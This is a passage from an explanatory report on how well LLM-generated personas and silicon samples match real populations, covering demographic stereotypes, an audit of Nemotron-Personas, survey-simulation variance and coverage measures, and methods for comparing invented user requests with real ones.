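The models sometimes went against gender stereotypes. All four made most chefs women, although women hold only 23% of these jobs, and Gemini made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in official figures. The overall shift for women is hard to interpret because the pooled estimate is −6 points at a typical occupation, but three of the four models have shifts of +7 to +11 points when analysed separately. The study used a single prompt, and the providers have since retired some of the model versions, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer models or other wordings.

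A developer might try to avoid demographic stereotypes by describing only someone's personality. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues gave five models the same 826 completed personality questionnaires, each with 24 yes-or-no answers. They asked the models to invent a person who fit each questionnaire, including the person's gender, race, religion, politics and sexual orientation.

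The share of women among the personas ranged from none for Llama 3.2 3B to 91% for GPT-3.5. It was 88% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 26% for GPT-4o and 22% for Llama 3.1 70B. About 99% or more of the personas from GPT-4o and both Llama models were white, and none of the five models produced a Muslim or Jewish persona. The shares barely changed over ten runs, so generating the personas again would not have fixed these imbalances.

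These results can't show what the right mix would have been, because GPT-4o, rather than real people, filled in the questionnaires. It was imitating a group that was four fifths women and had an average age of about 19. But the same answers can't imply both a population that is nine tenths women and one with no women.

Amidei and colleagues then changed the answers to give every questionnaire the maximum score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links the trait to being LGBTQ+, and warn that the models may be treating these identities as pathological. A developer who asks for more hostile test users may also unintentionally change the users' gender and sexual orientation.

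### An audit of personas drawn from official tables

Drawing demographics from official tables should prevent such extremes, and in the Korean edition of Nemotron-Personas it largely does for single attributes. Bae found that the shares of men and women were within 0.1 percentage points of the official figures, the shares living in each province were off by an average of 0.06 points, and ages also matched closely. But the share of people with a bachelor's degree was 7.1 points too high.

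Song and Hong checked the combination of sex, age group and province in the same dataset. Across the 204 cells, the total variation distance from the resident register of April 2026 was 1.81 points. Personas with the right share of each sex, age group and province, but no link between the three attributes, would have had a distance of 5.2 points. The distance from the 2024 census of Korean nationals was 0.56 points, about what a random draw of a million people from that census would give.

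The gap between 1.81 and 0.56 comes from the choice of official source and date. The register includes citizens who live abroad, while the census figure excludes them. The population also changes, and the register figures shifted by 1.6 points between January 2025 and April 2026. A claim that personas match "official statistics" is therefore hard to assess unless the provider names the table and the date.

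Occupation is where the dataset goes wrong. In the documentation, NVIDIA states that sex, income, education and field of study affect occupation independently, with no interactions, so Bae concentrated on these combinations. To measure the link between two attributes, Bae used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no link to 1 for the strongest possible link:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \times \min(r-1,\,c-1)}}$$

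Here *n* is the number of people, and *r* and *c* are the numbers of rows and columns in the table. $\chi^2$ is the sum, over all cells, of the squared difference between the actual count and the count expected if the attributes were unrelated, with each squared difference divided by that cell's expected count. For the town of care workers and electricians, the expected count is 50 in every cell. Each real count differs from this by 40, so $\chi^2$ is 4 × 40²/50 = 128, and *V* is √(128/200) = 0.8. The personas' counts differ by 20, which gives a *V* of 0.4.

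Sex and occupation are less strongly associated among the Korean personas (*V* = 0.209) than in official employment statistics (*V* = 0.362). The personas include too many women in male-dominated jobs and too few in female-dominated ones. Women make up 29% of the plant and machine operators among the personas, compared with 10% in reality, and 41% of the clerical workers, compared with 53% in reality.

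The ratio of the two values of *V* is 0.578, and Bae flags any ratio below 0.7. Bae describes this threshold as a fixed heuristic, and it is not a test of statistical significance.

The flag also depends on how job titles are sorted. Bae first used a word-matching program to assign the dataset's 2,120 titles to nine official classes. After Bae reviewed 757 titles by hand, the ratio rose to 0.725, or to 0.713 when the program's labels were used for the rest. Neither value triggers the flag. Small sorting decisions can have large effects, since the disputed class of building security guards alone affects almost 29,000 personas. Bae was the only reviewer and could see the program's labels while working, so the manual review isn't an independent check. But women still made up 29% of machine operators after the review, so there is strong evidence that the link is too weak, even though the flag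 itself is not robust.

The personas fail more clearly on military service. South Korean men must serve when they are young, and Bae estimates that 26% to 29% of those aged 19 to 22 are on active duty at any time. Among the male personas, the share is 1.1% at ages 19 to 25 and peaks at 1.7% between 31 and 35. Most of the soldiers in this dataset are therefore too old to be conscripts, which makes them a poor choice for testing an assistant meant for conscripts.

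The link between field of study and occupation is also weak. Only 40% of the personas with education degrees work in professional jobs, compared with 83% in an official survey of graduates. That survey covers recent graduates of four-year courses, so the two groups differ, but the gap grew when Bae restricted the personas to similar ages and degrees.

A good value of *V* doesn't guarantee that the combinations are right. For sex, age and participation in the labour force, *V* was 0.420 among the personas and 0.386 in the official figures, which passes. But 61% of male personas aged 19 to 29 were in the labour force, against 45% in reality, and participation among people over 60 was about 13 points too low. *V* measures the strength of a link, not its direction. If the men and women in the imaginary town swapped jobs, *V* would still be 0.8, so a developer should also check the individual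 cells.

Some attributes pass the audit. First names fit the year of birth, with old-fashioned names given to 14% of personas born before 1950 and 0.25% of those born between 1990 and 2007. Marital status by sex is within 3 percentage points of the official shares. But the problem with occupations in the Korean edition also appears in the American one, where about half of the construction labourers are women, compared with about 4% in the Census Bureau's figures.

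### When the census columns match but the answers drift

A persona set can pass every check on age, sex and region and still misrepresent people, because the language model adds details that no census covers. To find out what those details do, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, compared four levels of model-written content:

1. The first level contains only attributes such as age, sex, race and state, which the team drew from census tables of their joint distribution.
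2. At the second, a model adds measurable attributes such as income and occupation, choosing from fixed lists.
3. At the third, it also adds subjective attributes, including political affiliation and hobbies.
4. At the fourth, it turns the census attributes into a free description of the person.

The team started with 1,000 census profiles per American state and used six open models to generate about a million personas. Language models then took on these personas to vote in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections and answer 500 questions from real opinion surveys.

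The personas with only census attributes came closest to the actual votes. The more content the models wrote, the further the results moved towards the Democrats. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted for them, the free descriptions produced a Democratic win in every state in 2024, although Donald Trump won 31 states. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though the models had probably seen those results in training. Personas with more model-written detail also preferred an expensive green car to a cheaper one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The team had no human answers to these consumer questions, so it could not measure how far the personas' preferences were from those of real people.

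All four levels start from the same census profiles, so checking the census columns would not distinguish the set that came closest to the real votes from the set in which the Democrats won every state.

The drift could come from the personas, if the writing model invents too many people with progressive views, or from the answering model, if it picks the Democrat for almost any persona. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this by having every model answer for the personas that the other models had written. The drift persisted, so it doesn't depend on a model answering for personas it wrote itself. Within each pairing, the answering model stays the same and only the description changes, so the added text causes the drift.

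The answering models may still contribute to the error if they all tend to treat a warm, community-minded person as a Democrat, because even an accurate description could then lead to the wrong vote. The descriptions became more positive as the writing models added detail, with frequent words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and little about hardship. The choice of answering model can also make a large difference. Yi-34B, which the team examined separately, leaned heavily to the right in a simulation of the 2020 election. A developer can test the two parts separately by changing the writing model while keeping the answering model fixed, and then doing the reverse. Where a model has assigned party affiliations, the developer can also compare their shares directly with a survey.

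Comparing personas with what people write about themselves can reveal other distortions. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans six questions about their lives, values and skills, then had three models answer as people with matching demographics. The models repeatedly wrote about race, even when also given the person's age, job, nationality and relationship status. "Heritage" and "abuela" were among the most distinctive words for Hispanic personas, while the Hispanic participants wrote more about work, people and everyday life. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues recruited extra members of small groups, so their sample is suited to comparing descriptions within a group, but not to estimating how common each kind of person is.

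Neither study tested requests to an assistant, but a model may be less likely to write a message about debt or eviction when the persona is described as a proud and well-supported member of the community.

### Departing from the population on purpose

Developers sometimes want personas that don't match official figures. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (*Persona Generators*, 2026) argue that matching population shares is the wrong goal for stress tests, because rare users with extreme behaviour often cause the worst failures. If a type of user makes up 1% of the population, a random set of 25 personas has only a 22% chance of including one.

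A team at Google DeepMind instead tries to cover the full range of people. Personas for a food delivery app's customers, for instance, might cover every combination of diet and budget. A language model repeatedly rewrites the program that generates the personas, and the team keeps the versions whose personas give the most varied answers to questionnaires. On questionnaires not used in the search, personas from the resulting programs were more varied than a sample from Nemotron-Personas on all six of the team's measures.

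Paglieri and colleagues add that anyone who needs realistic shares can resample such a set later. This works only if they know the real shares and the set contains every kind of person that matters. The team measured variety on two or three dimensions at a time, so a set could cover those completely and still miss people who differ in other ways.

Another reason for departing from reality is to avoid stereotypes. When Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built the 743,010 personas of *PersonaFactory*, their models initially produced too many Swiss watchmakers and software engineers and too many farmers in Eastern Europe and Asia, so they drew occupations independently of region. The resulting combinations of region and occupation are deliberately unrealistic. This does little harm to their purpose, which was to vary how users write, but it would mislead anyone who used the set to estimate what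 Swiss workers ask about. Doan and colleagues state that the personas are not claims about how members of any nationality or profession communicate.

Official figures also reflect past discrimination, as van der Linden and colleagues point out, so personas can match them and still be unfair. A developer may reasonably want half of the engineers in a training set to be women, so the model doesn't learn to assume that engineers are men.

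Whatever the reason, the developer has to declare the choice, because users can't infer it from the data. Bae could not determine whether the flattened gender differences in the Korean occupations came from a decision by NVIDIA, from the language model or from the software's default settings. Bae recommends that providers publish a machine-readable list of the combinations they validated and those they treated as independent. Song and Hong ask for the source, date and population definition of every official table, and for the method of combining them.

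Without such a declaration, someone using a balanced set can easily mistake it for a representative one. Suppose one group makes up 10% of an assistant's users but half of a balanced test, and the assistant fails on 20% of that group's requests and 4% of everyone else's. The test is good for comparing the two groups, but its average failure rate is 12%. In actual use, the rate would be 5.6% if both groups sent the same number of requests per person.

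## What human surveys show about simulated respondents

Even when a persona file matches the census exactly, a developer doesn't know what the model will write for each persona. Most research on this question uses opinion surveys because they make comparison easy. Real people have already answered a fixed list of questions, and the survey recorded their age, sex, education and often their politics. A researcher can describe one of these people to a model, ask it the same questions and count how often the answers differ. Requests to an assistant are harder to compare because they aren't chosen from a fixed set of options.

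Researchers call a set of answers produced this way a silicon sample. The idea became popular after Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, an early language model, the backgrounds of respondents to American political surveys. The model's answers reproduced many of the overall patterns in the surveys. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) recounts that sceptics responded quickly. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with human answers to 1,498 survey questions and found that the models' opinions resembled those of some demographic groups more than others. James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play respondents to the American National Election Study. Its answers were much like the real ones on average, but they varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt and the date it was run.

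Whether a silicon sample looks good therefore depends on what the researcher compares. It can match the average answer but not how much people in a group disagree. It can also match both and still combine opinions in ways that no real respondent does.

### Averages

Simulated respondents do best on averages and rankings. Suchecki and Florès describe a test by PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive, in which models wrote free-text reactions to products from 57 human surveys and a program converted the reactions into ratings. The resulting ranking of products by purchase intent agreed with the human ranking about 90% as well as a repeat of the human survey would have.

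A single detail in the persona can make a large difference. In another study that Suchecki and Florès cite, telling the model which country each person lived in raised the median correlation between simulated and real averages for European countries from −0.03 to 0.52.

Political opinion is a harder test. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that synthetic surveys run by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares predictions for 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for synthetic polls and 6.4 for polling averages, on a measure that penalises large misses. Verasight sells human surveys, and 14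 races are too few to be conclusive, but the result agrees with Pew's.

The choice of model can change the direction of the error. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, asked three models to predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines, given each person's age, sex, education, income, religion and party identification. Among the real respondents, 70% agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% were neutral and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree. Gemini 3 Flash's average prediction was within 0.05 of the true average on a five-point scale, but it predicted the same answer for 63% of the respondents and a neutral answer for only 1%.

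A language model can predict survey results less accurately when it plays individual respondents than when it estimates the overall results directly. In 2026, researchers at Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies, surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer products. They then asked a model to estimate the overall share of each answer, with no information about the respondents, and separately had it play 996 people with matching demographics. Playing the individuals roughly tripled the error in the shares, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*.

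Suppose, for example, that 60% of people with a certain profile support a policy. If the model plays a hundred of them and gives each one the likeliest answer, it reports 100% support, which is 40 points too high. If it instead estimated the share directly and guessed 65%, it would be much closer. The hundred individual answers still match the majority view. Andrew Gordon, the first author of the Prolific study, reports the same pattern in the real data, where the method that was worst at reproducing the shares was among the best at naming the most popular answer.

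Asking for a probability distribution for each persona, instead of a single answer, reduced the error by 35% to 48%. Reweighting could not remove the remaining error, and no method was as accurate as a second sample of people. Prolific makes its money by supplying human participants, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But researchers without that interest have also found that personas' answers cluster too closely around typical ones.

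### Disagreement within groups

Survey answers vary for two reasons. People with different profiles tend to give different answers, and people with the same profile disagree among themselves. For an answer *Y* and a profile *X*, the total variance is the sum of these two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]$$

The first term measures how much average answers differ between profiles. The second measures how much people with the same profile differ from that profile's average.

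Suchecki and Florès estimated both parts for 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They built a persona from each respondent's attributes and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as that person. The table sets the total variance of the human answers to 1. The models' values in the lower row are approximations calculated from the shares of variance the study reports.

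| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that the profile accounts for | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Remaining variance | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The models overstated the differences between profiles and made people with the same profile too similar. In a chapter of its report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Pew similarly found that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

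Part of the human disagreement is noise, because people misread questions or change their minds. Even when Suchecki and Florès assumed that up to half of the variance in human answers is noise, the profile still determined the models' answers much more strongly than the human ones. Running the same persona again didn't restore the missing disagreement either, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the profile leaves unexplained.

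The models' answers also depended on fewer attributes than people's did. The personas included answers to a questionnaire about personal values, such as how much someone cares about tradition. These values accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers and about 70% of GPT-5-mini's, compared with about a third for people. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to have the most influence. When the team removed the most influential attribute, the second most influential took its place in 13 of the 15 questions.

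How much simulated answers vary depends on the model. On the vaccine safety question, Huang and Lee divided the variance of the predictions by the variance of the real answers. The ratio was 0.26 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.91 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's extra variance was not an improvement, because much of it came from vaccine sceptics the model had invented.

Huang and Lee also fitted a simple statistical model to the same six attributes, and its ratio was 0.71. Statistical predictions normally vary less than real answers because they leave out whatever the attributes can't explain. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) found the same loss of variety with conventional machine-learning methods on a European survey about AI. Prediction in general therefore loses some variety, but GPT-5.4-mini lost far more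 than the statistical model did.

Errors about a group can also come from training data. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson point out that online text rarely states who wrote it. When a text does mention a group, the writer is often an outsider. A model asked to answer as a member of the group may therefore say what outsiders imagine a member would say, which Wang and colleagues call misportrayal. Training also rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, so it tends to lose the differences between members of the same group, which they call flattening.

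To test for misportrayal, the researchers recruited 3,200 Americans and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023 then answered as members of each group, and the researchers used six measures of similarity to compare their answers with both sets of human answers. When the question was what life is like for a member of the group, the four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person.

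For example, when asked about immigration, a model playing someone with impaired vision began by saying that it "may not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". People with impaired vision have opinions on immigration for the same sorts of reasons as everyone else. The effect disappeared when the models judged whether social media posts were offensive, probably because such a narrow task leaves less room for identity to show.

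Wang and colleagues found two partial remedies. Giving the persona a name that suggests its group, such as "Darnell Pierre", instead of a label such as "Black man" often brought its answers closer to those of the group's own members. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, increased variety, but GPT-4's answers still varied less than people's. The models tested are old, but the team expects newer ones to have the same limitations if they learn mainly by predicting online text.

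Adding detail to a persona does not reliably make simulated answers more accurate. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on more than 70,000 answers from the American part of the World Values Survey. Personas with several attributes brought no clear overall improvement and often made the match with real answers significantly worse. Similarly, longer descriptions moved simulated elections further from the real results. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, adding more information about each respondent improved predictions of the midterm vote but worsened predictions of Donald Trump's approval rating.

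Changing the prompt can also improve the match with individuals while making the group less realistic. Huang and Lee tried six prompts that differed in style and in where they mentioned the person's party. They measured individual agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes small misses less than large ones. Agreement rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, but only seven of the gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On a question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, prompts written like a formal survey record raised Claude's agreement by 0.046 on average. They also moved the distribution of its answers further from that of the real respondents, which did not happen with the other two models. A developer who picks a prompt by individual agreement alone could therefore get a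 less realistic population.

### Links between answers

People's opinions are loosely connected. Someone who wants lower taxes is more likely than average to oppose gun control, but many people hold one of these views without the other. If a simulated population has too few such people, checking each question separately would not reveal it.

*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) measured these connections between answers for 28 models, using 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey of Americans. One measure is the share of variation that lies along a single main dimension, such as liberal to conservative. For two questions whose answers are scaled to have equal variance, this share is (1 + |*r*|)/2, where *r* is the correlation between the answers. A correlation of 0.2 gives a share of 60%, and 0.8 gives 90%.

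The models' answers were much more strongly connected to one another than people's were. They overemphasised the main dimension and lacked the weaker patterns that cut across it. When Barrie and Cerina controlled for demographic traits, the connections weakened far more for the models than for people, so the traits in the persona accounted for much of the connection between simulated opinions.

Suchecki and Florès found a similar loss in Europe with a measure called the participation ratio:

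$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the *k*th independent dimension of the answers. For 15 questions on the same scale, the ratio is 15 if the answers are all unrelated and 1 if a single attitude determines them all. It was 9.7 for the human respondents, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini, so the simulated respondents differed from one another in about half as many independent ways as the human respondents did.

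The way researchers ask the questions can also remove correlations between answers. In most earlier studies, the model answered each question separately, without seeing its previous answers. Only a simulated person's attributes then connect their answers, so among simulated people with the same attributes, the answers combine at random. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated answers to psychological questionnaires, also found that the amount of reasoning a model does before answering changes how the answers combine. A simulated sample can therefore have answers that are too strongly correlated across the whole population but uncorrelated among people with the same attributes.

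### Whole respondents

Correlations between questions still don't show whether the simulated population contains anyone like a given real person. The respondent coverage gap does, and Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Define the distance between two respondents as their average difference over all the questions that both answered. For a question with ordered answers, the difference is the gap between the answers divided by the length of the scale. For a question with unordered answers, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't.
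2. For each human respondent, find the distance to the nearest simulated respondent.
3. Take the 95th percentile of these distances, which reflects the people whom the simulation covers badly but ignores a few extreme cases.
4. Divide by the same percentile of the distances from each human respondent to the nearest other human.

If *H* is the set of human respondents and *G* the set of simulated ones, the result is

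$$\mathrm{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{H \to G}}{d^{95}_{H \to H}}$$

A value of 1 means that the simulated respondents cover the human ones as well as a second human sample would. Higher values mean that some real people have no close simulated counterpart.

The reverse measure, the off-support ratio, replaces the top of the fraction with the distance from each simulated respondent to the nearest human, $d^{95}_{G \to H}$. A value above 1 means some simulated respondents are unusually far from any real one. A value well below 1 can also indicate a problem, because the simulated respondents may all cluster around a few typical people.

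Consider four people who say, on scales from 0 to 10, how strongly they support higher taxes and higher public spending. Two models simulate them:

| Person | Human answers (taxes, spending) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 9 | 2, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 8 | 2, 2 |
| 3 | 8, 8 | 8, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 4 | 9, 9 | 9, 1 | 2, 2 |

The nearest other human is always one point away on both questions, a distance of 0.1. With only four people, the simplest choice is to use the largest distance instead of the 95th percentile.

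Model A's simulated respondents give the right answers to each question taken separately, but they pair low taxes with high spending and high taxes with low spending. Person 1 is 0.4 from the nearest simulated respondent, since one answer matches exactly and the other is off by eight points. No human is further from their nearest simulated respondent, so the coverage gap is 0.4/0.1 = 4. The off-support ratio is also 4, because the simulated respondents are unlike any of the four humans.

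Model B gives every simulated respondent the same plausible answers. Person 4 is seven points away from those answers on both questions, so the coverage gap is 0.7/0.1 = 7. But the answers are identical to Person 2's, so the off-support ratio is 0.

Kumagae and Kaneko applied both ratios to 2,594 American respondents to the World Values Survey and 5,453 respondents to the 2024 American National Election Study, using 100 questions from each survey. They grouped people by up to eight shared attributes, had each model generate 100 respondents per group, and compared these with random draws of 100 real members. The prompt for each new question included up to three of the model's own earlier answers.

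They also built three simple statistical generators from the human answers. The first draws the answer to each question independently, matching how often people in the group gave each answer. The second, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlations between answers to pairs of questions. The third, a latent class model, assumes each group contains two types of people who differ in how often they give each answer.

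| Generator | Values Survey: coverage gap | Values Survey: off-support ratio | Election Study: coverage gap | Election Study: off-support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
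| Independent draws | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Latent classes | 1.11 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| A second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All six language models did worse than even the independent draws, but in different ways. Gemini, Gemma and Llama were like a milder form of Model B on both surveys: they produced answers close to those of some real people and missed others. On the Election Study, the other three were more like Model A and produced unusual combinations of answers.

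Kumagae and Kaneko caution that the statistical generators are reference points, not direct competitors, because they were fitted to the same respondents who appear in the test. To see how much this helped, the team refitted them on 100 other people from each of the larger groups. Every language model still did worse than all three generators, except that Llama practically tied with the independent draws on the Election Study (1.273 against 1.272). The generators still had an advantage because they used human answers to the same survey questions. Nobody could build them without such answers, so the comparison mainly shows how useful answers from even 100 real people per group are.

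Errors in the share of respondents choosing each answer explain only part of the gap. When the team adjusted the simulated answers so that these shares matched the human ones for every question in each group, the gap on the Values Survey fell to between 1.13 and 1.15, which was slightly better than the independent draws but still worse than the copula. The rest of the gap comes from how each person's answers combine.

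Generating more respondents improved coverage slowly. With 10,000 simulated people per group instead of 100, the independent draws reached 1.00 on the Values Survey, while the three language models tested with this many people were still between 1.09 and 1.13. If the trend continued, the models would need at least 500,000 simulated people to cover 100 real people as well as a second human sample of 100 does.

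Larger models did not clearly solve the problem either. Replacing GPT-5.4-nano with GPT-5.4 reduced the gap on the Election Study from 1.39 to 1.26, about the same as the independent draws on the same groups. But the off-support ratio also fell, from 1.19 to 0.84. The larger model invented fewer implausible people, and the people it invented clustered more around typical ones. Asking a model to reason for longer had a similar effect, and changing the temperature barely affected coverage.

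Common measures of quality can miss all of this. One checks which of the groups' average answers rise and fall together from group to group, and compares this pattern with the human one. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling the answers to each question among a group's members leaves the score unchanged, even though it breaks up each person's set of answers. On the Values Survey, the independent draws scored 0.994 out of 1, while two halves of the human sample scored 0.995 against each other.

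The evidence covers only Americans, two surveys and ordinary prompts, and includes no models trained specifically for this task. Unanswered questions also exaggerate the gap a little, because people skip questions more often than models do. Correcting for this reduced the gap by at most 0.05, and all six models still did worse than the independent draws.

### Interviews and past answers

The most encouraging results come from simulations of specific people, based on much more than demographics. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the model the whole transcript whenever it answered as that person. They compared the model's General Social Survey answers with the person's, and had each participant retake the survey two weeks later. Since people don't repeat all of their answers, the team divided the model's accuracy by the person's consistency.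 If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the model matches 68%, the normalised accuracy is 0.85.

*AI-generated survey data*, a researcher's summary of the field, reports average scores of 0.85 for simulated participants based on interviews, 0.71 for those based on demographics alone and 0.70 for those based on a short personal description. The simulated participants also reproduced the same four out of five experiments as the real ones. Accuracy varied less across racial and ideological groups with interviews than with demographic personas, which addresses one of the most common complaints about silicon samples.

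A model can score high on accuracy without capturing how individuals differ. If 90% of people give the same answer to a question, a model that always gives that answer is right 90% of the time. The correlation between simulated and real answers is a stricter test, because it measures only how well the model captures those differences. Suchecki and Florès cite a set of 19 studies of "digital twins", simulations based on rich data about particular people, in which this correlation averaged about 0.2. More data about a person helped the twins capture relative differences between people but did not recover that person's exact answers. Park and colleagues warn that a simulation may predict individual answers well but misrepresent how attitudes vary together.

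Prolific also tried adding transcripts of interviews conducted by an AI moderator. This halved the loss of variety, but the result was still less accurate than asking the model for the overall share of people giving each answer.

Past answers to the same survey may be more useful than general background. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) recommends using a person's earlier answers whenever they are available, because they gave more stable traits and better predictions for new questions. Similarly, Kumagae and Kaneko found that coverage improved for all six models on both surveys when a model could see all of its own previous answers instead of three, though it never matched the copula's.

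Demographic personas can be good enough for some purposes. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues had four models answer questions about AI as respondents to a 2024 survey of the European Union. Several models preserved much of the real ordering of age and education groups on general attitudes, even when they predicted individuals poorly. The models had particular trouble reproducing attitudes towards specific uses of AI at work. Such a sample might be useful for finding out which of two groups is more enthusiastic, but not for measuring how enthusiastic they are.

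All the better methods need information from real people, gathered through two hours of conversation or from their answers to part of the survey. A developer who invents users because a product has none usually lacks this information, and the developer's personas are closer to the short descriptions that scored 0.70.

### When the model also chooses the question

All of these studies gave the model its questions. A prompt generator has to decide what to ask as well as how to ask it. For a persona *x*, a topic *t* and a wording *w*, this adds a step:

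$$Q(t, w \mid x) = Q(t \mid x) \times Q(w \mid t, x)$$

Surveys ask every respondent the same questions, so their results can't show whether a model would choose realistic topics. For example, a model could phrase a question about a broken boiler just as a tenant would and still write far too many questions about boilers.

The persona may have its strongest influence on the topics of requests. In surveys, the models relied on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. With no question to answer, a model may turn the most prominent attribute into the topic, so the moving company driver asks about moving a piano and the nurse asks about injections. But most consumer ChatGPT messages in mid-2025 had nothing to do with work, and a real driver probably asks about recipes, a child's homework or a sore knee more often than about pianos. These survey studies didn't test whether models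 choose topics this way, but the models' tendency to make people with the same profile too similar is a reason to expect it.

The survey researchers' methods apply to simulated users' requests more easily than their numbers do. A developer could adapt Prolific's comparison to check whether personas do better than asking a model directly what users request and how often. Kumagae and Kaneko's ratios don't depend on the subject, so a developer can calculate them with any measure of the distance between two requests or between two users' collections of requests.

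*The Persona Fidelity Gap* applies a similar idea to shoppers, who are closer to the users of a product than survey respondents are. The researchers learned a map of preferences from about 268,000 people who reviewed products on Amazon, then placed simulated shoppers on it. By one measure, personas based on real users' histories were about one-thirtieth as far from the real distribution as freely invented ones. Even so, only 4.6% to 9.4% of real users had a simulated one nearby. Simulated users in the same group had a similarity of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 means identical preferences, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matched real users. The same personas ranked individual products with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.85, so a developer who tested them one product at a time would probably have judged them successful.

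## Comparing the invented requests with real ones

A developer who has some real requests can compare them with the invented ones to check whether the generator chooses realistic topics and words its requests as people do. Even before launch, the developer can ask the intended users what they have recently needed to know. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) recommends collecting 50 to 100 such questions before deploying a question-answering system.

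### How to set up the comparison

The comparison is fair only if the same rules apply to both sets:

1. Sort the real requests by what each person wanted. Settle the categories at this point, and don't change them after looking at the generated requests.
2. Mix the two sets in random order, hide where each request came from, and label them all with these categories.
3. Compare the share of each category, and how far each set is concentrated in its most common categories.
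4. Compare the wording and the lengths, using medians as well as averages.
5. Compare the share of requests that the system can't answer as they stand, because they are too vague, depend on facts about the user or need information the system doesn't have.

The categories should come from real requests because the generator's source material is a biased guide to what people want. Categories taken from a set of company documents, for example, would cover every document but might leave many real requests under "other". For general chat, *ShareChat* (2025) has a scheme of seven categories: writing, practical guidance, technical help, seeking information, self-expression, multimedia and other. These are so broad that a recipe and a dispute with a landlord could both count as practical guidance, so most developers would need subcategories.

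Labellers may read a request differently if they know a model wrote it. Hiding the source reduces this bias but can't eliminate it, because they can often guess the source from the request's length.

To compare wording, the developer can count first-person phrases, repeated word sequences or the number of different words. *Validating Search Query Simulations* (Kruff, Bernard and Schaer, 2026) catalogues the measures researchers have used to compare simulated search queries with real ones, and provides software for the most common. A more general test is to train a classifier to tell invented requests from real ones. If it does no better than chance on requests it hasn't seen, it has found no systematic difference.

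Any two samples of real requests also differ somewhat, so the developer needs to know how much difference to expect. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with users from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. To get a baseline, it matched each real conversation with a different person's conversation that had a similar goal, and measured how much the two groups differed.

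### Jensen-Shannon divergence

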